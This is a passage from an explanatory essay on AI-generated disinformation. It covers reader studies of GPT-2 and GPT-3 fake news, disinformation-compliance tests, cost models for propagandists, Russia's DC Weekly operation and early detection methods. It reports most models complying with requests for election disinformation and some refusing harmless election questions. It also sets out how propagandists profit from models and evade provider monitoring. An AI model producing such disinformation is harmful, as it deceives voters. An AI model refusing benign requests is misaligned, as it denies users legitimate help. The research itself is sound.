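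Researchers soon tested this kind of control directly. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes a test in which models write headlines supporting a given thesis. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested full articles in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023). They chose 20 false or misleading narratives that fact-checkers had documented, such as the claim that police had arrested the financier George Soros in Philadelphia for election crimes, and had ten models write a total of 1,200 news articles supporting them. Half of the requests gave only the narrative's title, and the other half also included a one-paragraph summary.

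Members of the research team rated 840 of the articles, from seven models. Most models tended to support the narratives. The researchers singled out Vicuna and the largest GPT-3 model for writing convincing articles with new arguments and rarely disagreeing with the narratives. Falcon usually refused. Adding the summary significantly increased agreement with the narrative. It also supplied facts to models that had no knowledge of the war in Ukraine, which otherwise wrote implausible articles about it.

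The models produced fewer new arguments when given summaries, because they tended to repeat the arguments in the prompt, which is an advantage for someone who wants a precise story. Vykopal and colleagues had also tried models without instruction training, like GPT-2, and dropped them as "too erratic". The raters knew the experiment's purpose, so their scores are better evidence of whether the models followed instructions than of whether the public would believe the articles.

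### Control in 2026

*Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026) cites Vykopal and colleagues as evidence that current models can write convincing disinformation that follows a chosen narrative. The models in those experiments are now three years old, and newer ones follow detailed instructions better, so the experiments probably understate what a user can get from a model that does not refuse. The 2026 paper also generates climate disinformation with models that anyone can download, as part of a method meant to help counter it.

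In 2026, someone who wants a false news story can ask a language model for it in a sentence, specify the outlet, length, language and quotations, and request corrections if the first draft isn't what they wanted. GPT-2 could not revise a text on request, so its user could only change the opening and try again.

The limit on length also no longer matters for news. Leading models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, enough for a few hundred articles from a local paper. A user can put these in the prompt as examples of the paper's style, instead of fine-tuning the model for hours as the Middlebury researchers had to. The same capacity lets a model keep names and dates consistent across a long report or a series of reports on the same invented scandal.

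GPT-2's training data ended in 2017, but many current models can search the web before they write. They still make up details, as Vykopal and colleagues found with names, events and statistics, and Kalai and colleagues with birthdays. Search reduces this problem because the model can look up facts instead of guessing. In its story about the stolen nuclear material, GPT-2 invented an Energy Secretary. A model with search could have found that Rick Perry held the post and attributed the made-up statement to him.

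## How readers respond to machine-written news

Researchers have tested whether readers recognise machine-written text, whether they find it credible, and whether it changes what they believe. They test these separately because people can mistake a machine-written report for a journalist's and still think it is nonsense, or find it credible without changing any of their opinions.

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) is the main study of how readers reacted to GPT-2. The researchers concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". But in the first two of their three experiments, they asked respondents only whether the story was credible, not who or what had written it. OpenAI gave the researchers early access to GPT-2 and employed one of them, Miles Brundage, though Sarah Kreps paid for the work from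 her own research funds.

### A seized ship and an invented committee

Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a May 2019 New York Times article to continue. The article reported on a news conference at which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protested against the American seizure of a cargo ship, the Wise Honest. They explained the idea in *Not Your Father's Bots*, an essay for Foreign Affairs that Majalla reprinted. In the campaign they imagined, a person writes a false opening and GPT-2 adds enough quotations and detail to make it look like a full report. The details of the added text hardly matter, as long as readers accept the opening.

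The researchers started with the 355M model, the largest then available for public download. They kept three of the 20 continuations it generated and recruited about 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk as judges. About 125 of them read each continuation, and the other 125 or so read the real article.

Of the people who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible continuation and 58% for the least credible. With groups this small, the 11-point gap between the real article and the most credible continuation is only just statistically significant. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible continuation was statistically indistinguishable.

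These scores are high for such bad texts. In their *Appendix* (2020), Kreps and colleagues describe how they rejected continuations with poor grammar, factual errors or changes of subject. One rejected text turned into a recipe, with the instruction "Melt a glorious Easter cake in French but not that green." But the three texts they kept also have serious faults. One explains that "DPRK is the initials of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's father", when the letters stand for the Democratic People's Republic of Korea. Another quotes Ted Lieu, a real congressman, as chairman of the "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. In the third, an ambassador mentions North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations". The researchers gave the first two mistakes as examples of what they had filtered out, but both are in the texts they showed to respondents.

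Readers found the texts credible partly because the first 90 or so words of each were genuine New York Times reporting, which presumably made the rest easier to trust. The wording of the question also raised the percentages. Respondents could call the story very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible, and the percentages presumably combine the top two answers. Someone who skimmed the story and noticed nothing alarming would probably have chosen "somewhat".

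Kreps and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the two larger models, again with about 500 people for each. They made the task harder by giving the models only one sentence of the article for some texts. Solaiman and colleagues reported that respondents found the 355M model's texts credible about 66% of the time and the larger models' texts credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to the real article's. One continuation from the 774M model scored higher than the real article.

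The larger models still made mistakes, but readers needed more outside knowledge to notice them. One text from the 774M model calls the seized ship the Cheonan, a South Korean warship that sank in 2010. One from the 1.5B model calls it the Maersk Alabama, an American ship that Somali pirates hijacked in 2009. Both names look as plausible as the ship's real name, the Wise Honest, to a reader who doesn't recognise them.

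### The same test without an editor

A campaign that wants thousands of articles can't have someone choose each one by hand, so OpenAI ran another experiment without hand-picking the stories. It generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of the same New York Times article. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished last lines, but it did not reject any story for poor quality. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

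| Model | Hand-picked texts: readers who found them credible | Automated texts: average credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774M | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | about 75% | 6.91 |

A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of just under 3 out of 4, or roughly "somewhat believable", and 6.07 corresponds to about 2.7. The 355M model scored significantly lower than the other two, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other. The largest model's advantage came mostly from its best stories. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

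How far the smallest model lagged behind is less certain. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, cite Kreps and colleagues for a score of 6.65 for the 355M model, rather than 6.07, and 6.93 for the largest. If 6.65 is right, model size made little difference to readers.

The researchers also asked people in this experiment what they were thinking when they rated the story. Many said they couldn't follow its logic, and one complained that it described the US and North Korea fighting two "long and bitter nuclear wars". Others were impressed by the features GPT-2 imitates best. One reader called a story credible because it included statements from government officials of several countries, and another just wrote "Specifics and quotes". A third had doubts about an ambassador's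 name but remembered hearing about the missiles.

Solaiman and colleagues describe readers explaining away inaccuracies. These readers noticed a mistake or a missing source but still rated the story as credible because the events seemed plausible. Donald Trump's presidency made this easier, and one respondent wrote that with Trump in office "All bets are off". Readers saw a bigger difference between the models' stories in accuracy than in believability, but believability counted for more in their judgments. This may be why a much larger model gained so little credibility.

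Several respondents suspected that the story was fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it. In October 2019, few people outside the AI field had reason to consider that possibility.

### Party, warnings and policy views

For the remaining experiment, Kreps and colleagues chose a subject on which Americans already had strong opinions, the caravans of Central American migrants heading for the US border. They took the first sentence of one real story each from the Huffington Post (left-leaning), the Associated Press (centrist) and Fox News (right-leaning). The largest GPT-2 model wrote 20 continuations of each sentence, and two people ranked them to find the best.

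Each of the 1,506 respondents read one of nine texts, which were original stories, GPT-2's versions of them, or GPT-2's versions below a warning that the article might contain false information or AI-generated content. The researchers did not label the outlets, but readers could evidently tell each outlet's politics from the text. Democrats found the original Huffington Post story the most credible, and Republicans preferred the one from Fox News.

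According to a summary by Kreps and colleagues, the effect of the warning also depended on party. Republicans readily accepted that the story based on the Huffington Post might be fake. The warning made Democrats trust the Huffington Post version less but did not change their already low opinion of the Fox version. Respondents who read news online every day were better at telling GPT-2's stories from the originals and took more notice of the warning.

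None of the stories changed people's attitudes to immigration, whether or not the text suited their politics. Support for a border wall depended on party and hardly at all on which story people had read. Republicans who doubted a story because of the warning supported the wall as strongly as other Republicans.

The experiment could easily have missed small effects. The 1,506 participants were split among nine texts, so about 167 people read each one, only about 47 of them Republicans. Answers for any two texts had to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Everyone read a story about the caravans, and the researchers asked about immigration only afterwards. The results therefore show that different stories left people with similar opinions, but they don't show that reading a story had no effect.

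### Guessing who wrote it

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it tested whether readers could recognize machine-written news. Its researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site Newser and had models of eight sizes write articles to match, averaging 200 words. Software selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mix of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one.

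People trying to tell machine-written news articles from human-written ones would be right 50% of the time by guessing. They scored 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model, so they were paying attention. They scored 76% on articles from the smallest GPT-3 model, 62% on those from the GPT-3 model closest in size to the largest GPT-2, and 52% on those from the full GPT-3. They also scored 52% on longer articles from the full GPT-3, which were about 500 words and based on Reuters stories.

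Some articles were much easier to identify as machine-written than others. The most convincing was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of the people who gave an answer realised that GPT-3 had written it. The easiest to spot was about Joaquin Phoenix and a paper bag, though 39% still got it wrong. In that article, a television presenter tells Phoenix three times in a row that "you can change your mind".

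Practice may help people recognise machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which Mechanical Turk workers did no better than chance at this task, while university students who had first gone through several examples together did much better. Few people prepare like this before reading the news.

Williams and colleagues, mostly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, compared 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024, including a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They first tested whether the models would help with an election disinformation campaign, using 2,200 prompts for everything from news articles to social media profiles, posts and replies. Some of the requested content gave voters a false polling date or false identification rules. The rest was about members of Parliament and included invented accusations of crimes such as drug possession.

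Most models complied without any attempt to trick them. Overall, the models refused outright 12.4% of the prompts about politicians and 6.8% of those about voting. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts in any category. These three refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one, and they also rejected some harmless questions about elections. The oldest models, including GPT-2, rarely refused but often produced incoherent or unsuitable text.

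The researchers then showed some of this content to 2,340 people in the UK. Each person saw one model's writing mixed with an equal amount of human writing, and labelled each item as human or AI. For nine of the 13 models, the writing passed as human more than half the time. Llama 3 and Gemini had the highest averages, at 62% and 59%, and both were labelled human more often than the human writing was. T5 and GPT-2, the two oldest models, did worst. The odds of being labelled human were about 3.5 times as high for Llama 3's writing as for GPT-2's, so GPT-2's probably passed about a third of the time.

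Williams and colleagues count a model as indistinguishable from a person if readers accept more than 50% of its items as human-written. This threshold is too low, because readers who accept 52% of a model's items and 65% of the human ones can still tell them apart to some extent. Comparing a model's acceptance rate with the rate for human writing is a better test, and only Llama 3 and Gemini passed it on average across all types of content.

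More models beat the human writers at news than at any other kind of content. Williams and colleagues suggest that news is easier to fake because it already has a fixed, polished style. But the articles were only two sentences long, which left little room for the contradictions that spoiled GPT-2's longer stories. The human versions also came from another research team rather than from journalists. The models did worse on the local voting stories than on the ones about politicians.

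Even the newest of these models was more than two years old by late 2026. Ordinary readers who could not tell that GPT-3's articles were machine-written in 2020 are unlikely to do better with articles from its successors.

### Propaganda with a thesis

The most direct test of persuasion used real propaganda as its benchmark. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) collected six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. They summarised each article's main claim as a thesis. One thesis was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians rather than terrorists, and another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico.

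To create GPT-3's versions, the researchers gave the model a sentence or two containing the original's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded outputs only if they were too long or too short.

In a December 2021 survey, 8,221 American adults each rated six theses. They first rated four without reading anything about them, then rated the other two after reading articles on those topics.

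| What people had read about the topic | Agreed with the thesis |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all outputs | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

The original articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and GPT-3's raised it by 19.1, or 83% as much. A small amount of human work made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the originals. Removing the two articles that didn't make the intended claim made the remaining difference statistically insignificant. Editing the prompts to correct the English in the example articles and state the thesis plainly worked about as well.

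The 52.7% in the last row is less reliable than the other figures. Goldstein and colleagues chose the "best" of the three articles on each topic by which had produced the most agreement in the survey, so some will have come first partly by luck. A propagandist would have to pick the best article before publishing it, or pay for a survey like this one.

The measure of agreement also favored GPT-3, because the researchers decided what each article's main point was and built the prompts around it, while the human propagandists may have been trying to convey something else. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also asked whether each article seemed trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the originals. This was a low standard, since only 38.7% of readers trusted the original propaganda. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*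 describes a later survey of 880 Americans, in which articles that a real propaganda site published before and after adopting AI were also about equally persuasive.

A more capable model is not necessarily much more persuasive. Williams and colleagues cite a test of 24 language models in which the larger ones wrote only slightly more persuasive messages, mainly because they were better at staying coherent and on topic. Goldstein and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since two articles that missed the point accounted for about half of GPT-3's shortfall.

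### Repetition, labels and accusations of bias

Language models can also reword the same claim repeatedly. Campaigns on social media often post identical messages from many accounts, which makes them easy to recognise. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording makes such messages more effective. They had ChatGPT paraphrase copied posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen and the other spreading a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. The paraphrasing increased the variety of the wording by 44% while mostly keeping the meaning.

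The 1,200 participants saw copied posts, paraphrased posts or unrelated ones. Neither the copied nor the paraphrased posts significantly increased belief in the claims overall, although psychologists have often found that people are more likely to believe a claim after seeing it several times. Most participants rejected the claims to begin with, giving them around 2.5 on a six-point scale. Paraphrased posts did increase belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but Dash and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation.

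The paraphrased posts made participants think that more people agreed with the campaign's overall story. The copied posts had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was well within what chance could produce, so these results don't show that paraphrasing works better. However, people who saw identical posts became less willing to share them, and paraphrasing may be more useful for avoiding that problem.

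Telling readers that a machine wrote a text does not necessarily make it less persuasive. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports on an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans policy messages with different authorship labels. Messages labelled as AI-written still persuaded people, so knowing that a machine wrote a text is not much of a defence by itself.

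Telling people that a model is politically biased seems to reduce its influence more than labeling its text as machine-written. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, over three rounds, about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message claiming that the model was biased against their party, which reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Those who read the message argued back more and were less receptive. This experiment used conversations, not articles, so it is only loosely comparable with the one on labels. But both results suggest that people care less about whether a machine wrote something than about which side they think it favors.

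### Two surveys about a border wall

Kreps and colleagues found that GPT-2's stories hardly changed people's views, while Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-3's articles nearly doubled agreement with the claims they made. The human-written texts in each study followed the same pattern, so GPT-3's much better writing can't be the main reason for the difference. Real stories from Fox News and the Huffington Post did not change attitudes to immigration either, and real propaganda was slightly more effective than GPT-3's.

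A better explanation is that the researchers asked different questions. On the border wall, Goldstein and colleagues asked whether Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for it, while Kreps and colleagues asked whether people supported or opposed building more of it. Someone could easily come to believe the false claim about Saudi Arabia from an article without changing their opinion of the wall.

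Readers' existing opinions also limit how much an article can change their minds. Few Americans would have had a firm view on Saudi funding for the wall, and an article that asserts it may be the only information they have, but most had long since made up their minds about the wall itself. Almost 90% of Americans already had an unfavourable opinion of North Korea, so a critical article could hardly make it worse.

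The texts also had different purposes. Goldstein and colleagues built each article around the claim they later asked about. GPT-2 had only the first sentence of a news report to continue, and its stories did not argue for any policy. The version based on the Associated Press, which ends with the president of Ukraine holding a meeting, is unlikely to change readers' views on immigration.

Goldstein and colleagues' study was also better able to detect an effect, because it had over five times as many respondents and compared readers with people who had read nothing on the topic. Still, the smaller experiment would very probably have shown an effect if stories could move opinions on immigration by 20 points in opposite directions.

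Together, the two studies suggest that machine-written news is much better at making readers believe a specific false claim than at changing their political positions. A false belief can be enough for some purposes, such as keeping people from voting. A voter who believes a report that the election is a week later than it is may miss it, even if their opinions haven't changed.

### What surveys leave out

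The researchers in all these experiments paid people to read the text. Goldstein and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished the survey in under three minutes. Online, most people would scroll past such an article or read only the headline. A 19-point increase among people who read an article might therefore be a very small increase among everyone who had the chance to see it.

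Respondents also had little idea where the text came from. Outside a survey, readers usually see the site's name and often who shared the link. An unfamiliar site might make them more suspicious, while a friend's recommendation or a convincing imitation of a local newspaper might make them less so. Asking people to rate a text's credibility or guess who wrote it also makes them read more critically than they normally would.

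Another weakness is that Kreps and colleagues used only three or four hand-picked continuations for each model, all about one ship, so a single good or bad text could noticeably change the result. Argyle (2025) suggests solving this problem with language models, which can generate many versions of an argument in a consistent tone and style. Researchers can then separate the effect of the argument from the quirks of one message.

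Goldstein and colleagues think their experiment may underestimate the risk because propagandists could show people many articles that make the same claim in different words. But Dash and colleagues tested something similar with short posts and found little effect on belief. Neither experiment followed people who saw the same false story for weeks on sites they trusted.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Goldstein and colleagues measured agreement in the same survey in which people read the articles. They then told everyone that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false. This protected the participants, but it also meant that the researchers could not find out how many would otherwise have still believed the claims a month later.

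In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain point out that Russia's Internet Research Agency tried in 2016 to deepen existing opinions rather than change them. They also describe a tactic of producing so much noise that people stop listening to the news. A survey of whether people have switched sides would not detect either effect.

Williams and colleagues found a possible sign of this wider loss of trust. The more often participants mistook a model's text for human writing, the more often they mistook human writing for AI. The correlation between the rates at which they judged each kind of text to be human was −0.92. Some of this pattern comes from the experiment's design, because participants probably assumed that about half the items were fake and tried to balance their answers. Readers outside an experiment don't know the proportion.

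## What automation saves a producer of false news

Running a language model costs very little, but a propagandist may still have to pay someone to read its output and discard the bad articles. In 2019 nobody had shown that this was cheaper than hiring writers. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a 2020 workshop on GPT-3 where experts still disagreed. Some thought human labour might remain the cheaper way to produce disinformation and others expected automation to cost much less, but they agreed that the question should be studied.

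### The cost of a usable article

The basic calculation is short:

cost per usable article = cost of generating and reviewing one output ÷ share of outputs that are usable

Suppose a propagandist pays a writer $20 an hour to produce five short articles an hour, so each one costs $4. If the same person instead reviewed a model's articles, at 25 an hour, each would cost $0.80, plus a negligible amount for running the model.

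| Share of outputs that are usable | Outputs reviewed for each usable article | Cost of a usable article |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | $0.89 |
| 50% | 2 | $1.60 |
| 20% | 5 | $4.00 |
| 10% | 10 | $8.00 |

The model saves a propagandist money only if more than 20% of its articles are usable. At 10%, it would cost less to have the reviewer write the articles instead.

For a producer of false news, GPT-2's reliability mattered more than the quality of its best work. If OpenAI had improved the best tenth of GPT-2's articles until they could pass for Reuters reports but left the rest unusable, a usable article would still have cost $8. If half of the articles had been adequate, the cost would have fallen to $1.60. OpenAI's unicorn story was the best of ten attempts, so it showed what GPT-2 could write but not how much a steady supply of usable articles would cost.

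OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, well above the 20% needed to break even in this example. But a propagandist also needs the article to make the right accusation, and many reasonable articles won't. Kreps and McCain kept only the three or four most readable of every 20 continuations. At that rate, a usable text would cost $4 to $5.33, so the model would save nothing. A less careful editor might have accepted more continuations.

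The saving also depends on how fast a reviewer can work. GPT-2's contradictions were often several paragraphs apart, so a reviewer had to read to the end to find them. At ten articles an hour, each article costs $2 to check, and half the model's articles have to be usable for the producer to break even. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that getting a model to produce consistently convincing messages without much human oversight was "still difficult". Three years later, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* described reliability as the bottleneck, since a propagandist who has to edit every output heavily might as well hire writers.

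### Estimates based on Russian wages

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, replaced invented figures like these with estimates from real operations. Musser, a researcher at CSET, considered short social media posts rather than articles. Using a model with a human reviewer is cheaper than paying people to write when

(w/(αL) + IC) × 1/p < w/L

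Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and α is that person's reviewing speed divided by their writing speed. IC is the cost of generating one post, and p is the usable share of generated posts. If IC is close to zero, the condition becomes p > 1/α. In the invented example, reviewing was five times as fast as writing, so the threshold for p was one fifth.

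| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job advertisements and press reports on Russian operations |
| Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | Quotas in the same reports |
| Speed-up from reviewing instead of writing | 2 to 10 times | Studies of programmers using AI suggestions |
| Cost of generating one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 | AI companies' prices in 2023 |

Some of this information came from a reporter who applied in 2022 for a job at Cyber Front Z, a Russian propaganda outfit that expected its staff to write 200 comments per shift. The speed-up is the weakest of the estimates because it is based on checking lines of code, which is not much like checking the politics of a post.

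Musser calculated the result for 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. On average, a post written by a person cost $0.44, and a model broke even when 25% of its posts were usable. The 95% interval for the break-even point runs from 12% to 51%, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the speed-up. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, a summary for policymakers, adds that a model with half its posts usable was cheaper than human writers in almost all the combinations.

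If 75% of a model's posts are usable, the cost per post falls by about two thirds. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, the propagandist saves about $3 million on average, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few campaigns are that large. From data that Twitter released for 2018 to 2021, Musser estimated that the fake accounts linked to a country had posted more than 10 million tweets in only three cases. For comparison, governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. A saving of $3 million is useful to a government, but it would not let the government run a campaign it could not otherwise afford.

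A propagandist also needs a model. Zellers and colleagues spent about $35,000 on Grover. In the invented example, a model whose articles are usable half the time saves $2.40 on each, so Grover would pay for itself after about 14,600 articles. Musser found that propagandists would rarely have reason to train their own model once others were available. Fine-tuning an existing model might cost $600. Training one the size of GPT-3 might cost $4.6 million, which would be worthwhile only for a campaign of about 410 million posts.

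Many propagandists would use a commercial model, and the company running it could watch for misuse and close their accounts. Musser assumed that each closure would take up between half an hour and two hours of someone's time. If the only alternative were human writers and 75% of the model's posts were usable, the company would have to catch about 4% of all outputs to make the propagandist give up on the model. But if a model that anyone can download works 90% as well, the propagandist can switch to it, and monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

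### What the cost model leaves out

Musser's estimates cover only the writing. Running a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing their posts, and a model doesn't reduce that expense. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost by two thirds saves only 13% overall. Musser also warned that a model reliable enough for tweets might not be reliable enough for news articles, where there is more room for mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues generated 18 propaganda articles with GPT-3, and 16 of them (89%) were on message. That gives a rough indication of reliability, but being on message is a low standard for "usable".

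The estimates also leave out improvements in quality, which may be worth more than the savings. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, political consultants and influencers. They found that AI was most useful for working in other languages, turning text into video and varying the wording of posts. An Indian influencer said that if the captions in a campaign are too similar, people realise someone has paid for them. Campaigns in India still hired people to post because their labour was cheap.

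Not all propagandists try to minimise costs. Musser pointed out that a government department whose budget depends on its number of staff has little reason to replace them with a language model.

Models have become much cheaper to run since Musser's analysis. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) cites industry reports that prices fell by more than 90% in two years. This saves little if a person still checks every output, because under Musser's assumptions generating a post costs about 1 cent on average and reviewing it costs about 9 cents. A producer saves more by skipping review, but then the bad posts are published too.

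### DC Weekly switches to AI

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website, posed as a Washington news outlet that had begun as a weekly paper more than 20 years earlier. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) traced it to a network that spread false stories about Ukraine. The weekly paper had never existed, and none of the site's 17 journalists appeared to be genuine. The profile of its senior political correspondent, "Jessica Devlin", used a photograph of the author Judy Batalion.

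For about two years, DC Weekly mostly copied articles word for word from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. Software replaced the source's name with "DC Weekly" but made mistakes, so some articles described Jim Hoft, who founded The Gateway Pundit, as the founder of DC Weekly.

On 20 September 2023, the site began publishing articles that matched no other text on the web. Many had the same facts and pictures as a Fox News story from the same day but different wording, and they averaged around 200 words. Linvill and Warren concluded that a language model was rewriting the Fox News stories. Fewer than 1% of the articles ended with a note about the model's instructions, which confirmed this. One note said that the article did not mention Fox News, "as per the given instructions". Others showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards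 the US government and NATO, and for favourable treatment of Republicans and Donald Trump. At least one note said that the article was neutral and did not follow the "biased preferences" in the instructions.

An editor who read each article to the end would have deleted these notes, so the operators evidently published many articles without checking them. The practice continued in a later pro-Russian campaign. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) found leaked instructions on 50 of 84 French-language sites from that campaign. They also found signs that it used downloadable models, as Musser's analysis would predict.

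### Output, subjects and persuasiveness

Because the switch was sudden, researchers could compare the site before and after it adopted AI. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues downloaded nearly all of DC Weekly's articles before the public learned of the operation. They analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day. It had cut its output sharply in the two months before, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that cut as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. But the slowdown may mean that the operators were reorganising the site, and they could have added money or staff at the same time. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other internal changes, and there was no similar site without AI for comparison.

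The increase also doesn't show how much AI saves compared with human writers, because DC Weekly had been copying these articles for almost nothing, not paying people to write them. A plausible explanation for the increase is that AI gave the site more material. Before the switch, it depended on a few partisan sites whose articles already had the right slant. Afterwards, it could add that slant to any Fox News report, or translate an article from Russian state media. Wack and colleagues had no information about the site's costs, so the size of any saving is unknown.

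They also measured whether the site's subjects became more varied. A program divided the vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated the share of each article that belonged to each topic. From these shares, the researchers calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. With natural logarithms, an article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. For an article with two topics, this is roughly equivalent to the second topic's share rising from 8% to 17% of the text. Entropy also rose when the researchers used other numbers of topics, from 4 to 48.

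Wack and colleagues interpret this as a broader range of coverage, but the average measures how much each article mixes topics, so a site that published one article on each of 28 topics would still score 0. The change in sources is better evidence that the range widened. A separate program scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned a subject. Scores rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October for guns, and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The war between Israel and Hamas began that October, but the increases remained after the researchers accounted for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

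Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 Americans to find out whether the extra output had lowered the articles' quality. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and agreed on the main claim of each. Reading articles from either period substantially increased agreement with their claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. People found the website about equally credible in both cases, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.51), and the AI articles did not make them less willing to share.

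The survey used only ten articles from each period, all on one subject, so it could have missed a small loss of persuasiveness. It also can't isolate the effect of the rewriting, because the sources had changed along with the method. It does show that the operators could replace articles by human partisans with largely unchecked AI text without a noticeable loss. The study counted articles, not visitors, so the number of people who read either kind on the site itself is unknown.

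### Filler and planted stories

Most of the AI-written articles were probably there to make DC Weekly look like a working news site, so that visitors who followed a link to a false story would be more likely to trust it. Almost any competent rewrite of real news is good enough for this purpose, so the share of usable articles in the cost formula was close to 100% even without a reviewer.

The operators had to keep out articles that would look odd. On the first day, the model applied its cynical tone to everything. A weather report about Hurricane Lee became an attack on Fox's forecasters for "Profiting off Fear and Misery", and a story about a 9/11 ceremony got the headline "Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance". Linvill and Warren suggest that these blunders may have led the operators to have AI select the stories as well. Some later articles ended with an importance score and the reasons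 for it. One story about alleged abuses by the US tax authority scored 75 because it might affect public trust in government. An editor would otherwise have had to choose the stories, so automating the selection saves labour that Musser's model does not include.

The operators produced their most important false stories differently. In one, a woman claimed in a video that she had served Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, while working at Cartier in New York. She said Zelenska had spent $1.1 million there and had got her fired, and she showed a receipt. The Italian news site Open found that she was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg. The video appeared on YouTube on 30 September 2023, and African news sites reported it within days. One of them, Nigeria's The Nation, listed its report among sponsored content. DC Weekly then published the story under Jessica Devlin's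 name, and people shared it in English on X well over 20,000 times. Linvill and Warren found at least 11 other false stories that followed the same route between August and November.

A language model could have written the text of the Cartier story in seconds, but the campaign also needed a performer, a fake receipt, other news sites willing to run the story and accounts to promote it. Linvill and Warren judged that inventing the lie was much easier than making it appear to spread on its own.

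## Detecting machine-written text

DC Weekly's operators exposed their use of AI by publishing the model's notes about its instructions, but more than 99% of the AI-written articles had no such note. Without one, a detector has to rely on statistical differences between the words people use and the words a language model produces. OpenAI tried several detection methods on GPT-2 in 2019 and considered none of them accurate enough to use alone.

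### Word counts, probabilities and fine-tuning

The simplest method is to train a classifier from scratch on examples of human and machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues describe one that counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts. It learns a score for how strongly each word or pair suggests machine-written text, then adds up these scores for the whole text. Half of the test texts came from WebText and half from GPT-2, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right about 88% of texts when the machine-written half came from the smallest GPT-2, and 74% when it came from the largest.

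These figures are for text sampled from all of GPT-2's possible tokens. When GPT-2 chose only among its 40 most probable tokens, detection accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. Excluding the less likely tokens makes word frequencies unusual, which a program can detect by counting words.

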